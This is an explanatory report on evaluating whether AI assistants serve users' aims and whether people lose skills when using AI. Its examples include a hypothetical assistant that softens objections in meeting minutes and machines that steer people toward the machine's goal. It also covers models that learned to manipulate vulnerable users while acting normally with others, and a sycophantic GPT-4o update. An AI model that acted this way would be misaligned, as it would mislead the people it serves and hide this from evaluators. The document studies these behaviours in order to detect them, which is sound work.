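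## Checking whether the AI serves the person's aims

The office manager wants a faithful record of her meetings, but a misaligned assistant might tone down disagreements. When a colleague says a plan will fail, the assistant might write in the minutes that he "raised some considerations".

She might correct the minutes by restoring what the colleague said. Or she might let a few softened remarks through at first and eventually come to think that minutes shouldn't include disagreements. Either way, her director sees no sign of a problem. Her corrections would at least show up as differences between the assistant's draft and the version she sends. Once she stops making them, the two versions match, and the falling number of corrections makes the assistant appear to be improving.

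People can also repair only what they notice. A softened remark still reads naturally, so it is harder to notice than a wrong name, which looks wrong to anyone who knows the team. An evaluator who finds that the manager catches 90% of wrong names can't assume that she catches 90% of softened remarks.

### Telling a clumsy assistant from one with another aim

An assistant may fail to give the manager what she wants because it is clumsy or because it has a conflicting aim. Switching to a more capable model will often fix clumsiness, but if the assistant has a conflicting aim, a more capable model may just pursue that aim more effectively.

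The direction of the errors helps show whether they are random, since random mistakes would make some remarks too mild and others too harsh. Suppose an evaluator compares the minutes with the recordings and finds 20 altered remarks, 18 of them milder than the original. If both directions were equally likely, 18 or more would be milder about once in 5,000 times.

A one-sided pattern can still come from a lack of ability. For example, the assistant may transcribe raised voices badly and fill the gaps with bland phrases. To check, the evaluator can ask it to list who objected and in what words. If the list is accurate, transcription isn't the problem. The evaluator can then tell the assistant to put the objections back. If they return without being softened and stay in later drafts, the assistant probably needed a clearer request. If they disappear again, or end up in an appendix that nobody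 reads, a conflicting aim becomes more likely.

In an evaluation, an aim is a result that the system keeps moving toward even when circumstances change. Evaluators can use this definition without deciding whether software can want anything.

### Steering someone who makes no mistakes

A person can end up serving a machine's aim even if they always make the best choice available to them. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) demonstrated this with a very simple game. The 2023 preprint describes three main experiments, each with 20 people recruited online. *Scientific Reports* published the work in August 2025 (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2025).

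Each person moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1. A bar on the screen showed the person's cost, and the instructions were to keep it as small as possible. The machine chose another number, m, which also affected the bar. The machine had a cost of its own, but the screen showed neither that cost nor m. The two costs were:

person's cost = ½h² + (7/30)m² − ⅓hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

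machine's cost = ½m² + h² − hm

The person would do best with h at 0.1 and m at 0.7, and the machine would do best with both at 0. Neither side controls both numbers, and game theory offers several predictions of where h and m will end up.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone, though both might do better if they changed together. Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned two classic games into movement tasks and found that pairs of people mostly settled at Nash equilibria. Individuals who played both sides, using both hands, found the cooperative solution.

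In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side, the leader, knows how the other will respond and chooses accordingly. In a *reverse Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader commits to a rule for responding to the other side, such as "whatever you do, I will do half as much", and picks the rule that makes the other side's best reply suit the leader.

The table shows what each side would pay at these points, calculated from the two cost functions.

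| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.276 | 0.373 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum (reverse Stackelberg) | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

One experiment varied how fast the machine adjusted m to reduce its own cost. At the slowest setting, m stayed fixed and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At the fastest setting, the machine instantly copied the person's number, and people settled near the Stackelberg equilibrium. Their cost there was little more than half their cost at the Nash equilibrium, while the machine's cost was the same at both.

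In another experiment, the machine slightly changed its rule in every second trial to measure how people reacted, then switched to the best rule given that reaction. People adjusted to the new rule, and the machine measured again. After ten rounds, the outcome had moved most of the way to the point where each side correctly anticipates the other. This helped the person and hurt the machine, so a machine doesn't necessarily benefit from modeling its partner.

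The machine did gain in the remaining experiment. It set m to L times h, starting with L = 1. In every second trial it used a slightly different L, then compared its cost across each pair of trials and moved L in the direction that had lowered the cost. It needed no information about what the person wanted. Over ten rounds, L fell toward 5/11 and the outcome moved to the machine's optimum.

The cost functions show why people went along with this. With m equal to (5/11)h, the term −(22/75)m becomes −(2/15)h and exactly cancels the term (2/15)h. What remains is

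person's cost ≈ 0.096 + 0.397h²

which is smallest when h is 0, where the machine wants it. If m had stayed fixed at 0, the person could have moved to −0.133 and cut the cost to 0.087. But under the machine's rule, m moves too, and the same step raises the cost to 0.103. Anyone who explores with the cursor finds that every move makes the bar taller, and sensibly stays put.

The loss was also hard to see. The bar's height was the square root of the cost, so a rise in cost from 0.080 to 0.096 would have made the bar only about 10% taller over 20 trials. In pooled questionnaire responses from 120 people in these and similar experiments, the median participant rated their own performance much closer to "perfect" than to "failure".

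Whether the machine seems to have harmed people depends on what it is compared with. Their final cost of 0.096 is higher than the 0.080 where this experiment started, but lower than the 0.144 they would have with a machine that never adapts. A company that compared the steering machine only with the fixed one would conclude that steering helped people.

Under the same cost functions, a person who kept the cursor at 0.2 whatever happened would have done better. The machine's cost would then have been 0.04 × (½L² − L + 1), which is lowest when L is 1. That was its starting rule, so the machine would have stayed there and the person's cost would have remained 0.080. The steering works only because people respond to each change, so a test should include some partners who don't.

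The results fit the theory closely, though it is safer to say that the final actions came near the machine's optimum than that they reached it. They did not differ significantly from the optimum, but the p-values were 0.06 and 0.07, and the reported test statistics correspond to about ten data points rather than 20. Further experiments support the main finding. When Chasnov and colleagues placed the machine's optimum at nine different points, people's actions followed it, and the steering also worked with differently shaped cost functions.

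More information doesn't necessarily protect people. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed some participants a small map of their cost at nearby cursor positions. With the map, outcomes moved back toward the Nash equilibrium, which was worse for the person. The map showed costs as if the AI's number would stay the same, so it may have encouraged people to ignore how the AI would respond.

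These games are far simpler than office work, and the researchers told people what to aim for. Twenty people using a robot that assisted their wrist movements also settled into what *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* calls an "apparent Nash equilibrium", so the approach isn't limited to cursors. But the manager has no bar that shows how well the minutes serve her, so she would find it even harder to notice that she was giving way.

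### The spoiled tomato soup

An AI can also work against someone's plan because its training didn't account for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the cooking game Overcooked. In a kitchen called Distant Tomato, players can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes. The tomatoes are farther away, so onion soup is the quicker way to score.

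The researchers trained an agent using Strouse and colleagues' method, with self-play partners that had all learned to cook only onion soup. When a person started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions. A mixed soup earns the team no points, so the person's soup was wasted.

This was partly a conflict of aims, since the agent's training had rewarded only the game's score and the person wanted tomato soup. But the agent also played the game badly, because a finished tomato soup would have scored and the mixed soup didn't. A more capable agent trained only to score points would have helped with the tomatoes once the person had started. A conflict of aims and a lack of skill can therefore come from the same gap in training, and an evaluator who sees one should look for the other.

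To fill the gap, Yu and colleagues developed Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP). They first trained simulated partners to pursue hidden preferences by giving each one random rewards for events in the game, such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, while its teammate tried to maximize the ordinary score. They removed near-duplicates and added an equal number of partners that pursued the ordinary score. They then trained a new agent with the whole group. The agent couldn't see its partner's rewards, so it had to infer the partner's goals from the partner's behavior.

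They tested it with a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes into the pot whatever the agent did. The HSP agent averaged 277.9 points with this partner, while three agents that had trained without hidden preferences averaged between 15.6 and 23.3.

Yu and colleagues then recruited 60 volunteers and divided them among five kitchens. The volunteers first played freely and ranked the agents by how much they helped, clearly preferring HSP. Afterward they had to score as high as possible. In Distant Tomato, the three other agents put a wrong ingredient into a pot of tomatoes about 0.4 times on average and never added a tomato to such a pot. The HSP agent made about half as many wrong placements and added a tomato an average of 1.41 times.

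The scores alone would have hidden much of this. When people cooked onion soup, HSP averaged 340 points and the others between 325 and 344. Yu and colleagues point out that people who want a high score may adapt to the AI's strategy. Someone who gave up on tomato soup would then look like someone who had wanted onion soup all along. Letting people play freely first, as Yu and colleagues did, gives them a chance to show what they want before a target changes it.

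One limit of HSP is that the researchers had to list in advance the events people might care about, which is easy in a kitchen with a few ingredients but much harder for office work. An agent trained this way also came last when paired with people in Wang and colleagues' comparison of four agents, so allowing for different preferences doesn't guarantee a good partner.

### What people's feedback reveals about their aims

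Developers often use people's choices and ratings to try to learn what they want. But people may choose differently when they know an AI is learning from them.

*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Participants responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half supposedly from an AI and half from people. Of the 213 participants in the analysis, 110 had learned beforehand that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session.

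People who thought they were training an AI rejected more of the offers of $3 or less. They received 5% of the result of one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $3 offer cost them at most 15 cents.

Participants who rejected unfair offers while training the AI might have wanted better offers for themselves later. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some participants that only other people would meet the AI they trained. These participants also rejected more unfair offers than the control group, and the researchers found no difference between them and those who expected to meet the AI themselves. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people wanted to make the AI fair, but acknowledge that they may instead have hoped others would do the same for them.

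People who change their behavior while training an AI can keep the change after the training ends. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI kept the behavior they had adopted when they came back to play again, even though they had been told that their answers would no longer train one. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), people rejected unfair offers even when accepting them would have earned them more both immediately and later.

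Feedback may therefore measure something other than what the developer intended. The participants' choices may show how they want an AI to treat people, rather than which offers they would normally accept. Both could be worth learning, but an AI that mistakes the first for the second will get people's ordinary preferences wrong. Similarly, the office manager might rate a nearly acceptable draft harshly to teach the assistant a lesson.

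Developers can influence feedback too. Many train language models by asking people to compare two outputs and then fitting a mathematical model to their choices. In 2025, Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested three ways of getting people to choose as such a model assumes: showing them the quantities the model uses, training them to follow it, and changing the wording of the question. Each had a significant effect. The researchers wanted clearer data without changing what people wanted. But if a developer has taught people to answer the way a model assumes, their answers are no longer good evidence that the model describes people correctly.

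An AI might also learn to change the preferences people use to judge it. Suppose the manager wants ten objections in the minutes and the assistant includes four, so she is 40% satisfied. The assistant could raise that to 80% by including eight, or by leaving the minutes unchanged and persuading her that only five objections matter. A training process that rewards satisfaction would reward both equally.

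In 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues analyzed this problem mathematically. They compared eight ways of defining what an AI should aim for when it can influence preferences, and found that each either risked encouraging unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. In a related study, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these made up only 2% of the total. They behaved normally with the rest, so an average over all users would hardly have changed.

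### What has happened in deployed systems

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories or simulations, but two public cases show parts of the problem in real products. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to produce racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. Tay's users had different aims from the participants in Lauren Treiman's research, who wanted the AI to be fair. Treiman said in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that this was encouraging, but that "other people might have different agendas".

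In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered and agreed with people too much. OpenAI said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. In small trials before the release, users had seemed to like the model, but some expert testers had said it felt slightly off. The ratings and trials measured how much the model pleased people, which it had become good at doing.

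Neither case shows users slowly giving up an aim because their assistant worked toward another. To show that, researchers would have to record what people wanted before they used the assistant and compare it with what they accepted months later. Logs from deployed products rarely include what people wanted beforehand. For now, the laboratory results show that people can give way without noticing, but not how often users of current assistants do.

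### A test for yielding

An evaluator can record what people want before they see anything from the AI. For example, participants could watch a recorded meeting and each privately mark ten remarks that the minutes must keep without softening them. They should do this first because even an AI's prediction can influence people. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), over 40% of participants treated an AI as able to predict their behavior. This more than tripled the odds that they gave up a guaranteed reward, and it cut earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%.

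The aims should also stay private. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants knew that a researcher would review their use of AI. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they followed it 6.9 percentage points less often than the control group, which followed it 79% of the time. People who expect someone to compare their aims with their minutes might also resist the assistant more than usual. The person who runs the session therefore shouldn't see the marked remarks, and participants should know that.

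Next, participants produce minutes with the assistant, and the evaluator saves both its first draft and the final version. The share of the gap that people give up is

share given up = (remarks wanted − remarks in final minutes) ÷ (remarks wanted − remarks in AI's draft)

A share of 0 means that the person got everything they wanted, and a share of 1 means that they accepted the AI's version. The test needs new users, established users, and a separate group of established users told not to give way. It also needs some people who write the minutes by hand, because people forget things even when they don't use an AI.

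| Group (invented averages) | Remarks in AI's draft | Remarks in final minutes | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | – | 9 | – |
| New users | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| Established users | 4 | 5 | 83% |
| Established users told not to give way | 4 | 9 | 17% |

The established users ended up furthest from their own aims, with only five remarks in the minutes. They restored just one remark each, so a count of corrections would suggest that they had the fewest problems. Established users who were told to insist got nine remarks into the minutes, as many as people who wrote by hand. They had the same experience and the same quality of draft as the other established users, who could probably have restored the remarks too but let them go. If the insisting group had also ended up with five, the evaluator would have to find out whether they had missed the changes or the assistant had kept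 undoing their corrections.

All three groups received a draft that left out six of the ten remarks. These omissions count against the assistant even when the final minutes are nearly perfect, because the person restored the missing remarks. The evaluator should therefore report corrections as evidence about the AI and note whether they change the draft in a consistent direction. Six corrections that all restore objections are stronger evidence that the AI's aim conflicts with the person's than six that fix a mixture of names, dates and objections.

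Evaluators should measure whether people notice manipulation separately from whether they follow it. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a study of manipulative tactics in chatbot conversations, does this. Its *compliance rate* is the share of steered decisions in which people choose the option the AI steered them toward. An evaluator should subtract the rate at which people choose that option without steering. If 60% choose it with steering and 45% without, the steering accounts for 15 percentage points.

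Afterward, the evaluator can ask people for their impressions of the assistant before mentioning manipulation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) did this and counted how many said the AI seemed to have an ulterior motive. People who notice the steering and still go along with it may need an easier way to object, while those who don't notice need someone to show them what changed.

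Before relying on such a test, the evaluator should try it on one assistant instructed to soften disagreements and another instructed to report them exactly. If the results don't differ, the test is too weak to clear a real product.

### When people have good reasons to change their aims

The test judges the AI against the person's first aim, which can be unfair to the AI. The manager may find that colleagues speak more freely when the minutes don't quote them, and decide that milder minutes are better. If so, her aim changed because she learned something about meetings, and the change shouldn't count against the AI.

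People do learn useful things from machines. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, some groups of people learned from machine players and passed on what they learned to later participants. For four generations, these groups played more like the machine and earned more than groups without machine players. Their methods had changed, but their aim was still to earn as much as possible. The manager's case is harder to judge because what she wants from the minutes has changed.

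Aims can also change when people find out what a machine can do. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* describes people who start with a wrong idea of a robot's abilities and change what they try to achieve as they learn more. Someone who stops asking for tables because the assistant formats them badly has adjusted to a limitation, while someone who starts asking for summaries in three languages has discovered an opportunity. A simple measure of how far someone has moved from their first aim would count both as departures.

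The evaluator can show people their original aim next to the final result and ask whether they prefer the change, and why. This catches some unwanted changes, but people who have adapted to the assistant may approve of whatever it taught them to expect. Checking whether the change lasts without the AI doesn't show that people have good reasons for it either. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study kept rejecting unfair offers after the training had ended, which suggests that habits can persist as well as considered decisions.

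Random assignment gives stronger evidence. The evaluator gives half of the new users an assistant that softens disagreements in the minutes, and the other half one that spells them out. After a month, each user says privately what good minutes should contain. If both halves now prefer milder minutes, they probably learned something about meetings. If each half now prefers what its own assistant produces, the assistants changed people's aims, much as the players' cursors followed the machine's optimum wherever Chasnov and colleagues put it.

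## Testing what people can do without the AI

The office manager took minutes by hand for years before her company bought the assistant. If it stopped working, she would have to take them by hand again, and nobody knows how good they would be. An evaluator could find out with a withdrawal test, which measures what people can do when they no longer have the AI.

A poor result could mean that her skill has faded from disuse or, for a colleague who joined after the assistant arrived, that the skill never formed. Either of them may also have learned another skill instead, such as preparing recordings and spotting the assistant's usual mistakes. People often call all of this "deskilling", but each outcome needs its own comparison. To show that a skill faded, the evaluator has to know how good the person once was. Showing that it never formed requires comparing people who learned with AI to similar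 people who learned without it, and finding out whether another skill has taken its place requires testing that skill too. A NASA presentation on airline accidents draws part of this distinction, between skills that have atrophied and general skills that pilots never really acquired.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument that automation can undermine the skills it depends on. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mostly about people who run industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who watch the system and take over when it fails. Operators need more skill than usual during a failure, because they often have to take unfamiliar actions under pressure. But they no longer do the routine work that used to keep them in practice.

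An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how much to adjust and when, so someone who has only watched the automation may control the process like a beginner. Diagnosing faults gets harder too, because people recall knowledge more easily when they use it often. Operators who ran a plant by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

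Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have. This matters for evaluations because people who try out a new system have usually learned the job without it. The office manager knows what good minutes contain because she has written hundreds. Her successor may not know, so the company's results could get worse when she retires even if the assistant stays the same.

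Bainbridge argued from other people's research and did not measure anyone's skill before and after automation. The argument also applies better to machines that rarely fail. Bainbridge noted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, and that the most successful systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training. By the same reasoning, an assistant that makes mistakes every day may preserve its user's skills better than one that rarely makes them.

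### Pilots who seldom fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. All had trained thoroughly in flying on basic instruments, but only two said they at least sometimes turned off all the automation to stay in practice. None practiced navigating by radio beacons without the flight management computer.

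The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. When they controlled the aircraft by hand, they usually kept to the assigned course, speed and altitude. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. Without the flight management computer, four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, and seven misjudged the point at which they had to break off the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made no significant navigation errors.

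The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three faults. When the altimeter lagged, every pilot said something was wrong, but five didn't check the other altimeters, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were false, 15 of the 16 pilots came close to a stall, and half of the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

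Casner and colleagues had no earlier measurements of these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. The pilots may never have been good at diagnosing such faults, and those who reported at least some practice with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. A 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues provides stronger evidence that skills fade. They trained people to fly on instruments, then stopped them from flying for four months. The trainees' hand-eye skills held up well, while their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly. But they had stopped flying altogether, whereas airline pilots still supervise the automation.

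Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their skills by actively following what the automation does, but the correlation could also exist because weaker pilots are more easily distracted.

### Doctors before and after AI

The most cited evidence in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish clinics introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines a patient's colon. The date determined whether the AI was on, so doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

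| Examinations | Number | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, with AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points, with a 95% range of 1.6 to 10.5. An evaluator who had only the last two rows would credit the AI with a gain of about 3 points, even though doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had before it was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomized trials overstate the benefits of AI because doctors in the group without AI may have been using it on other days, and so may have become worse at working without it.

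The result with the AI on suggests that something besides a loss of unaided skill may have lowered both rates. If doctors' skill was all that had changed, an effective AI should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps all of it. Poland suspended its screening program on January 1, 2022, partway through the study, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they didn't know why 37% of the patients had come, or how long the doctors had looked. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also lists season and trends over time as possible explanations, and calls the finding an early signal.

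A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
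|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, and neither group was significantly better or worse afterward than at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so their decline may have been temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

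The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the published uncertainty range runs from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience during the trial, which could have masked a decline. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Other studies suggest that doctors' skills hold steady or improve. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady over three years after clinics adopted it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own, but it reviewed past records of only six doctors. Overall, the evidence doesn't show that AI generally makes doctors worse at finding polyps.

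### People who learn with AI from the start

The evidence that AI can prevent a skill from forming is stronger, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of GPT-4 with nearly 1,000 high school students. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor had instructions designed to protect learning. PsyPost reports that the students were in about 50 classes at a Turkish school and had four 90-minute sessions in the fall of 2023.

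On practice problems, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. When the researchers took the AI away, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely prevented this harm, but students who had used it lost most or all of their 127% advantage. So scores with AI were a poor measure of what students had learned. The GPT Base students learned less than their classmates, which is different from losing something they already knew.

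In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a similar test with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could ask an AI chat assistant for help. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the others averaged 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

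The largest gap was on debugging questions. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how the library fails. People need debugging skills to check an AI's code, but they may not develop them if they leave such errors to the AI.

How people used the AI may matter too. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. But the participants chose how to use the AI, and people who ask conceptual questions may be better at learning anyway. The website Engineer's Codex adds that the groups were tiny, the quiz didn't test writing code, and the exercise was one short tutorial. InfoQ (2026) quotes the writer Tom Smykowski's objection that the experiment shows how AI affects learning new things, not how it affects programmers in general. That objection is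 fair, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether experienced programmers lose their skills.

AI doesn't always hinder learning. In *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (2025), high school classes that did interactive English homework with GPT-4 learned as much as classes with ordinary homework, and one group learned more. The tool's design, the subject, or the students could explain why these results differ from those for GPT Base.

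There is less evidence about longer periods. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that practice habits differed between cohorts of elite programmers in a way that fits AI use, but its tests can't establish that AI was the cause. A meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no reliable link between how long students used generative AI and its effect on their learning. Neither result shows what happens to an established skill over years of disuse.

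### Which skills still matter

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand, so an evaluator would learn little about their work by testing them on it. A pilot who can't navigate by radio beacon is a hazard only if the aircraft might one day have to rely on beacons.

The evaluator should therefore first ask when anyone would need the skill. The office manager might need to take minutes by hand during an outage, or in a confidential meeting that nobody may record. She also needs some of that skill to use the assistant well, because someone who can't tell a decision from a suggestion won't notice when the minutes record one as the other. Fast handwriting matters only when she takes the minutes herself, so the company could let that skill fade if it had another way to cover those meetings.

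The manager may be better off if she has replaced her old skill with skill at managing the assistant. The evaluator can test this new skill by giving her drafts with known errors and counting how many she fixes. But part of the skill is adapting to one particular assistant, and an update could make that part less useful.

### How a team score hides fading skill

Compensation depends on skill, because people can correct only the errors they recognize. The two teams in the first section both scored 0.98. One had an AI that was right 90% of the time and a person who caught 80% of its errors, while the other had an AI that was right 80% of the time and a person who caught 90%. If both catch rates (d) fall to 0.4, the first team's score becomes 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 and the second's becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.88.

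| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Team score at first | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Team score when d = 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Uncaught errors per 1,000 cases | 20, then 60 | 20, then 120 |

The team with the weaker AI loses more because it depended more on the person. Both scores fall here because the AIs stayed the same, but in practice a better AI can hide the loss. If the weaker AI improves from 0.8 to 0.95 while the person's catch rate falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the team still scores 0.98. But if both versions of the AI are right only half the time on some rare kind of case, the team's score on those cases falls from 0.95 to 0.80, and an evaluator who looks only at the overall result won't see it.

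A catch rate can fall because people have lost skill or because they put in less effort when they think the AI is good. The evaluator can separate the two by asking people to search one set of drafts for errors as carefully as they can. If the catch rate returns to 0.9, they still have the skill but have stopped checking, and a shorter list of things to check may help more than training. If it stays at 0.4, they probably need practice.

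Counting how many AI errors people catch also takes fewer cases than waiting for the team score to change. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 0.8 to 0.6, an evaluator needs about 80 AI errors at each measurement. If the AI is right 90% of the time, detecting the same change from the team score takes about 1,140 cases at each measurement. The evaluator can collect known errors from old drafts or plant them, but planting many in everyday work would distort the result. Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a machine if someone artificially increases its failures.

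### Running a withdrawal test

The evaluator should measure people's unaided work before they get the AI. Suppose a company plans to give the minutes assistant to 40 people. Each person first writes minutes without it from the same few recorded meetings. The evaluator then randomly chooses 20 to get the assistant now and 20 to get it six months later. The second group shows how much scores change for other reasons, such as a new template or familiarity with the test.

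If people already use the AI, the evaluator can no longer measure a true baseline. The evaluator can instead grade meeting minutes written before the office had the assistant, or compare staff with similar people at an office that doesn't have it. Both comparisons are weaker than a true baseline because the meetings or the people may differ.

At each later test, people do the same kind of task without the AI, with the same time limit and grading. The conditions have to match for the scores to be comparable. In one pilot analysis in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), students scored much higher on assignments where AI was available than on supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so the gap can't be attributed to AI.

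The evaluator also has to make sure that people work without AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25% did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then switched to a recruitment platform that allowed screen recordings, which they used to check that people complied. A withdrawal test that lets people choose their tasks could also miss the ones they can no longer do alone, since many developers in METR's follow-up study held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI.

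The test needs difficult cases as well as routine ones. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested could mostly fly by hand, and their worst problems appeared only when instruments failed. For the minute-taking task, the evaluator could include a meeting in which two people with similar voices disagree, or one in which the group reverses an early decision in the last five minutes.

People may underestimate or overestimate how much AI has harmed their skills, so asking them is no substitute for testing them. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students in Bastani and colleagues' study who had used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned. Scientific American cites a survey in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians in the United States feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey doesn't show how many had lost any.

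### Telling lost skill from a missing tool

Anyone who suddenly loses a familiar tool works worse for a while. The manager may have to find her old template and remember how she used to mark decisions. If the evaluator tests her only once, this brief disruption will look like lost skill.

The evaluator can reduce the problem by giving people time to set up and one practice task that doesn't count. People should then do several unaided tasks in a row, without feedback, and be tested again after a month of normal work with the AI. The table shows two possible sets of scores for the 20 people with the assistant.

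| Invented average scores | Before AI | First unaided task | Fifth unaided task | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 80 | 81 | 83 | 83 |
| With AI, if they mainly missed the tool | 80 | 70 | 82 | 81 |
| With AI, if they lost skill | 80 | 70 | 72 | 71 |

On the first unaided task, the people who had AI have fallen 10 points and the comparison group has gained one, a relative loss of 11 points whether they mainly missed the tool or lost skill. By the fifth task, the relative loss is one point if they mainly missed the tool and still 11 if they lost skill. If they had recovered to 82 and then dropped back to 72 a month later, the skill would have returned quickly but faded without practice, so they would need to refresh it more often.

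The kinds of mistakes people make also help show how serious the problem is. Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the old radio equipment correctly, and 15 reached the beacon, so Casner and colleagues concluded that the pilots' other mistakes didn't come from forgetting how to operate it. Similarly, if the manager struggles with her template but records every decision correctly, she probably just isn't used to working without her tool. The problem is more serious if her minutes look perfect but leave out decisions.

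### Where and how often to test

Testing on the job shows how people perform on real cases under real pressure. The Polish clinics' system switched itself off on some days, which made it easy to collect results without AI and kept doctors from choosing when to work alone. But if doctors' skill has faded, patients get worse care during the test. Testing this way can also take a long time. To detect a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in a single doctor's detection rate, an evaluator would need about 820 unaided examinations from before the AI arrived and 820 from after.

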